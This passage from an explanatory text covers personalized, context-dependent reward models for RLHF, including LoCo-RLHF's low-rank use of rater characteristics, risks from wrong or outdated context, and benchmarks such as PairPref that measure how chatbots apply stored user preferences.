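The personal reward models in the previous section learned a vector for each rater from that person's choices. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, instead use recorded facts about the rater, such as age and education. Their method, LoCo-RLHF, can therefore score responses for someone who has never compared any. It asks, for example, whether a question about stars came from a five-year-old or from someone with a scientific background. The reward is

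x · Θ e,

where x lists the rater's characteristics, e is the embedding of the prompt and response, and Θ is a learned matrix that connects them.

With 20 characteristics and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, Θ would have 81,920 entries. Lee and colleagues assume that a few underlying factors explain most differences between people, so they write Θ as the product of two thin matrices. With three factors, these matrices together have (20 + 4,096) × 3, or 12,348, entries. The model can then learn from fewer comparisons, but it could miss the effect of a characteristic that the few factors don't capture. Like the simple model of foods and cooking methods, the formula needs interaction terms if one characteristic changes the effect of another.

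Knowing the characteristics also helps when a chatbot's users differ from the people who trained it, because a change in the mix can reverse a ranking, as with smoked and grilled salmon. If allergy cases fall from 40% in training to 10% in use, recipe A becomes the better choice, by 2.8 to 2.3. A developer whose model has separate values for the two contexts can find this by reweighting those values, even if the chatbot must give everyone the same answer.

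Lee and colleagues also account for limited data by choosing the policy whose worst-case reward across the plausible values of Θ is highest. If one answer has an estimated reward of 2 that could be as low as 0.5, and another has an estimated reward of 1.5 that could be as low as 1.2, the method picks the second.

In simulations, LoCo-RLHF came closer to the best possible reward than two methods without the low-rank assumption, though its advantage shrank as the number of underlying factors grew from one to five. It also did better on PersonalLLM, but the "characteristics" there were random numbers, and a low-rank formula like the method's own generated the choices. The tests show that the method can find such a structure when it exists. It remains unclear whether real people's ages and education predict their preferences in this way.

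### Wrong, incomplete and outdated context

A reward model that relies heavily on context is also more vulnerable to mistakes in it. The Mistral model trained on reversals was right 98.5% of the time when given the correct criterion. If someone swapped the two criteria for each pair, it would be right only 1.5% of the time, while a model that ignored context would stay at about 50%.

On ordinary prompts, adding a guessed context could do more harm than good even if the guess is wrong fairly rarely. Suppose a model is right 77% of the time without context, 91% with the correct context and 30% with a wrong one. Adding context then improves accuracy only if the guess is wrong less than 23% of the time. A developer could reduce the risk by averaging the scores over several plausible contexts, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using one guess.

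When the recorded context is incomplete, the original problem remains on a smaller scale. If the record includes "dinner for six" but not allergies, comparisons from such dinners still mix those with allergies and those without, and the scores follow the Borda count within that mixture. *CUPID* (2025) tests whether language models can infer a user's context-dependent preferences from past conversations. It assumes that a single factor, such as a person or a place, defines each conversation, but real dinners usually involve several.

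Context can also go out of date. *HorizonBench* (2026) covers users whose preferences change over a long history of conversations, and notes that a score based on an old preference ranks responses by a reward that no longer matches what the user wants. A preference can also hold in general but not fit the current situation. In an example from *PrefDisco* (2025), Alice may want plain language for a medical question if she is facing an emergency herself, whatever she prefers at other times. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) concludes that no static model can capture such variation, although a fixed model could if it received the situation as input.

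Current chatbots often fail to use the situation even when they have it. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. The user's stored preference and request were the same in both situations, but the preference should have guided the answer in only one. The models handled both situations correctly in 24% to 66% of pairs when they chose from four written replies, but in 4% to 18% when they wrote their own. In the writing test, they applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs.

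Telling the models that a preference can be true but not applicable helped with the multiple-choice version, where Claude Opus 5's rate of wrongly choosing the preference fell from 11.5% to 3.6%, but it did not solve the problem in free writing. *BenchPreS* (2026) found a related pattern with formal messages. Models that applied preferences more often where they were appropriate also applied them more often where they were not. This suggests that the models differ mainly in how strongly they apply preferences overall, and less in how well they judge the situation.

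Some of the failures PairPref counts are debatable, however. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee has just enough credit at a market to buy coffee from a self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 recommended skipping the urn and visiting another shop later. Another language model, acting as judge, marked this as a failure to fit the situation, but a person with that preference might well have agreed with the advice. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered one option for each situation without choosing between them. Such an answer could be the most useful when a request is as ambiguous as Dan's and there is no record of where he is.
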